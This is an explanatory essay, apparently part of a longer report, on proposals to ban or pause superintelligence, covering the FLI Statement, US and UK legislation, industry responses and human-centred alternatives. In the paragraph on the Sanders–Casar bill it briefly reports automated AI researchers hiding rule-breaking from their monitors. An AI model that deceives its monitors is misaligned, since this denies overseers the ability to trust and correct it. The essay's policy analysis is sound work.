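The best-known call to stop short of superintelligence is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named some of its unusually varied supporters. They also include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from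 a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The Statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, which its introduction describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Developers could still exceed human level on particular tasks, for example with software that reads scans better than every radiologist. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower threshold, defining superintelligence as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at 60% of tasks would count as superintelligent under the press release's definition but not under the introduction's.

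Under either definition, the prohibition would not cover a collection of specialist systems like AlphaFold. Goldfeder and colleagues ultimately want a single system that could quickly learn to outperform people at anything, and the prohibition would cover such a system once it had learned enough tasks.

Supporters of the prohibition argue that nobody yet knows how to control such a system and that the harm could include human extinction. Russell says in the press release that this is not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Several signatories add that people don't need superintelligence to get most of what they want from AI. These signatories would rather have controllable tools for problems in medicine, energy and education.

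Both conditions for lifting the prohibition are vague. If 80% of experts thought superintelligence was safe and 20% thought it would kill everyone, people could reasonably disagree about whether that was a broad consensus. Experts may also need to study systems close to superintelligence before they can agree, in which case the prohibition could block the evidence needed to lift it.

Public support is easier to measure, though the campaign has overstated it. In a US poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have counted everyone outside the 5%, which would include anyone who was undecided. The 64% is a better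 measure of support, and still a clear majority.

The demand has since moved into politics. In March 2026 trade unions, religious groups and campaigners endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign page from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, includes a declaration that repeats the Statement's two conditions and adds others, such as an off-switch for every powerful system.

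In September, US senator Bernie Sanders and congressman Greg Casar proposed a law to ban superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban would cover AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or that could destroy humanity. The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new government department had written safety rules. It would forbid "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including a system's ability to deceive people, change its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. These last limits are absolute, since they don't depend on how well people do the same things. Read literally, the limit on deception could cover systems far below superintelligence, such as the automated researchers that hid their rule-breaking from their monitors.

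*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers supported a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach. According to an official answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain prefers existing regulators to deal with most AI where people use it. This suits insurance claims software, because a financial regulator can stop an insurer from using a bad system, but it offers little protection against a system that does harm inside a laboratory before anyone uses it. The debate continued in October, when the Welsh MP Ben Lake planned to call for binding limits and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

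AI companies have moved partly towards what the Statement asks for. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes how others in the industry resented the suggestion that companies could not ensure safety by themselves. Slower development still leads to superintelligence, so it falls well short of the Statement's demands.

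### Competition and the cost of waiting

One common answer to the Statement is that a country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. Trump told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives a more careful version in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He therefore wants developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up.

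*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a later essay in which Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The US lead over China is much shorter, so a slowdown by one country would not be enough. Lifland would pause first, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed, development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

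Much of this disagreement depends on how far ahead the leading country is and how long safety work would take. A country one year ahead could pause on its own for a year of safety work and keep its place. If the work took five years, the country would lose its lead after the first year and spend the other four behind, unless its rivals had also agreed to stop. The Sanders–Casar bill would require the government to seek such agreements, but would start the pause at home without waiting for them. An agreement would need inspections, because each side would gain by cheating.

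The competitive argument is also incomplete, because winning the race helps only if the winner can control what it has built, and the Statement's supporters doubt that it can.

The other common answer is that people will die because of the delay. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a one-year delay would lead to about six million deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so by this rough calculation the delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in 1,300. If controllable tools could prevent nine-tenths of those six million deaths without superintelligence, the delay would lead to only 600,000 deaths, and the required reduction would be about one in 13,000.

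This calculation counts only people alive today, and including future generations would strengthen the case for waiting. But the calculation supports a delay only if the delay makes extinction less likely. A pause that careful developers followed and careless ones ignored might make it more likely.

### Exceeding people within limits

Microsoft proposes to keep most of the benefits of superhuman AI while avoiding the worst risks. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that focus on particular problems, have limited autonomy and stay under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, expects a series of narrower superhuman systems to be easier to control than one system designed to beat everyone at everything. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company would accept less than maximum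 capability in exchange.

Suleyman's main example is medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, reached 85% on a series of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for the best doctors. The essay also puts experts' usual pass rate in the low single digits. It doesn't say how many doctors took part or whether they could look things up, so the figures are better evidence of a large gap than of its exact size. They also measure only accuracy, and a hospital would need to know how many of the missed cases involved dangerous mistakes before relying on the system.

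The proposal's main weakness is that it is unclear where the limits lie. A medical system has a fairly clear purpose, but Suleyman also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, make decisions and get things done, which would require it to be good at nearly everything. Suleyman promises "real restrictions on autonomy" but doesn't specify what the systems may do unsupervised, so an outsider could not check whether Microsoft had kept the promise. He also concedes that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, and that overcoming this will take coordination between companies and governments.

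A LessWrong post, also titled *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, shares and welcomes the essay but objects to its claim that "humans matter more than AI". The poster worries that Suleyman will use the claim to dismiss every ethical concern about how people treat digital minds. The essay does not discuss the difference between giving humans priority and giving AI systems no weight at all.

### Replacing the human yardstick

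In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson objects to human-like AI on the grounds that machines that imitate people also replace them, so workers lose bargaining power to whoever owns the machines. He argues that workers keep some bargaining power when machines augment them instead, by helping them do things they couldn't do before.

The distinction is useful but less reliable than it sounds, because a tool that helps each worker can still reduce the number of workers. If software let every assessor handle twice as many claims and the number of claims stayed the same, the insurer would need only half its assessors. The other half's jobs would depend on whether cheaper claims handling brought in more business or created new work.

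*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues against making AGI the goal of the whole field. One problem is that people can use the term without noticing that they disagree about what it means. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but the paper cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately defined it as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Researchers who believed they shared OpenAI's goal might not have accepted that definition. Another problem, which the paper calls "generality debt", is that developers who promise a system for everything can put off deciding what it is for and how to test it.

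Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals, chosen by more people, instead of a single vague one. They accept that defining AGI better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do with their levels, might solve some of the problems. But they think AGI appeals to people because it is one grand goal, which works against variety, and that the term attracts hype however well anyone defines it.

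They suggest that if the field must have a single goal, it should be supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, since both sides of the dispute over superintelligence say they want it. Their criticism also doesn't apply to most human comparisons. The insurer's target, for example, specifies particular assessors and claims, so it is the kind of specific goal they recommend.

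*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, by Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, proposes testing how much better a person does with the AI, as well as whether the AI beats the person. The paper cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that the most accurate AI is not always the best teammate, because people may be unable to predict when it will fail. The insurer's steady agent is right on only 80% of claims, but its errors are all on the same type of claim, so accuracy rises to 98.4% once assessors take over that type. Software that is right 96% of the time would do worse than this if nobody could tell which of its decisions to check.

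The evidence on teamwork is mixed. The paper describes a study by Chen and Chan in which non-experts wrote better when a language model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when it wrote the first draft for them. It also cites a review which found that adding an AI to a team often reduced communication and trust. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that tests with people are slow, expensive and harder to repeat. They would use cheap tests of the AI alone for early screening and test with people when systems are close to release. For a first trial, they suggest having programmers fix real software bugs with and without AI, then testing whether their own skills have improved or declined.

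A larger difficulty is that a human partner may eventually make the results worse. If an AI gets 99% of claims right and an assessor who gets 92% right has the last word on every claim, the pair will get 92% right. The insurer would then need a reason other than accuracy to keep the assessor involved, such as accountability or the value of the work to the people who do it.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

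Some of these disputes would end if people had better evidence, and others would not.

| Question | Type | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI of roughly human ability safer than superhuman AI? | Fact | Whether good behaviour continues as systems gain ability and power |
| Can people check superhuman work? | Fact | Trials in each field, such as mathematics or research planning |
| Would rival countries keep an agreement? | Fact | Inspections, and what happens when they find cheating |
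| Can controllable tools provide most of the benefits? | Fact | Results from narrow and general systems on the same problems |
| What should people keep doing themselves? | Value | No measurement; people have to choose |
| How much risk is acceptable, and who may decide? | Value | No measurement; people have to choose |

The factual questions are hard, but some have partial answers. People can check a superhuman proof but often can't check superhuman judgement. Imitating people, quantilizing and building human-level alignment researchers all depend partly on the first question. The evidence on that question is thin, because a system that behaves well with little power may not behave well with more.

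If somebody proved that superintelligence was perfectly safe, Amodei would have much less reason to slow down, and the first condition in the Statement would be met. The second condition would still have to be met, because the public might not want superintelligence, and Price and Vold's worry about autonomy would remain. If somebody instead proved that AI could not be built safely, Amodei's position would change, since Anthropic would then stop, according to the passage that Lifland quotes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, so even the answer to whether AI is safe may differ from one developer to another.

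People often defend a value with a factual argument, which can fail when the facts change. An insurance assessor might argue that software should never refuse claims because it makes too many mistakes, but that argument will fail once the software makes fewer mistakes than the assessor. If the real objection is that a family whose house has burned down should hear bad news from a person, the software's accuracy is irrelevant. The insurer can act on that objection by requiring a person to phone the family, however good the software becomes.

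### Superhuman ability and human reliability together

A system can have both a superhuman target and a human-calibrated one, in the reliability sense, because the two measure different things. A hospital could require a diagnostic system to identify more diseases than its best doctors and to make dangerous errors no more often than they do. The insurer could also set both targets, although its software so far meets only the accuracy target.

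The two requirements compete when a developer has limited time and staff. Work that makes a system better at difficult problems may do little to make it more consistent or to reduce its worst failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Some work helps with both, such as correcting a common misreading of claim forms. But if customers and investors reward only the headline score, developers will tend to postpone other work on reliability.

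They also conflict over when to release the software. Suppose the supplier needs another year to bring severe errors down to the assessors' rate. At a million claims a year, waiting would mean about 44,000 more mild errors and 4,000 fewer severe ones than releasing it now.

The insurer may be able to avoid this choice by using the software only for simple claims. Suppose four-fifths of claims are simple, and the software gets 97% of these right and makes 0.5 severe errors per 1,000. On the complicated fifth, it gets 92% right and makes 23 severe errors per 1,000. If assessors handle the complicated claims at their usual error rates, overall accuracy stays at 96%, while severe errors fall from 5 per 1,000 to 0.6. The combined system meets both requirements immediately, but the insurer must still pay people to settle a fifth of claims.

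This arrangement depends on recognising complicated claims before the software decides them. It also becomes harder to use as a system's purpose broadens. An insurer can list and test each type of claim it receives, but the developer of a system meant for nearly all mental work has no complete list of tasks from which to remove the dangerous ones.
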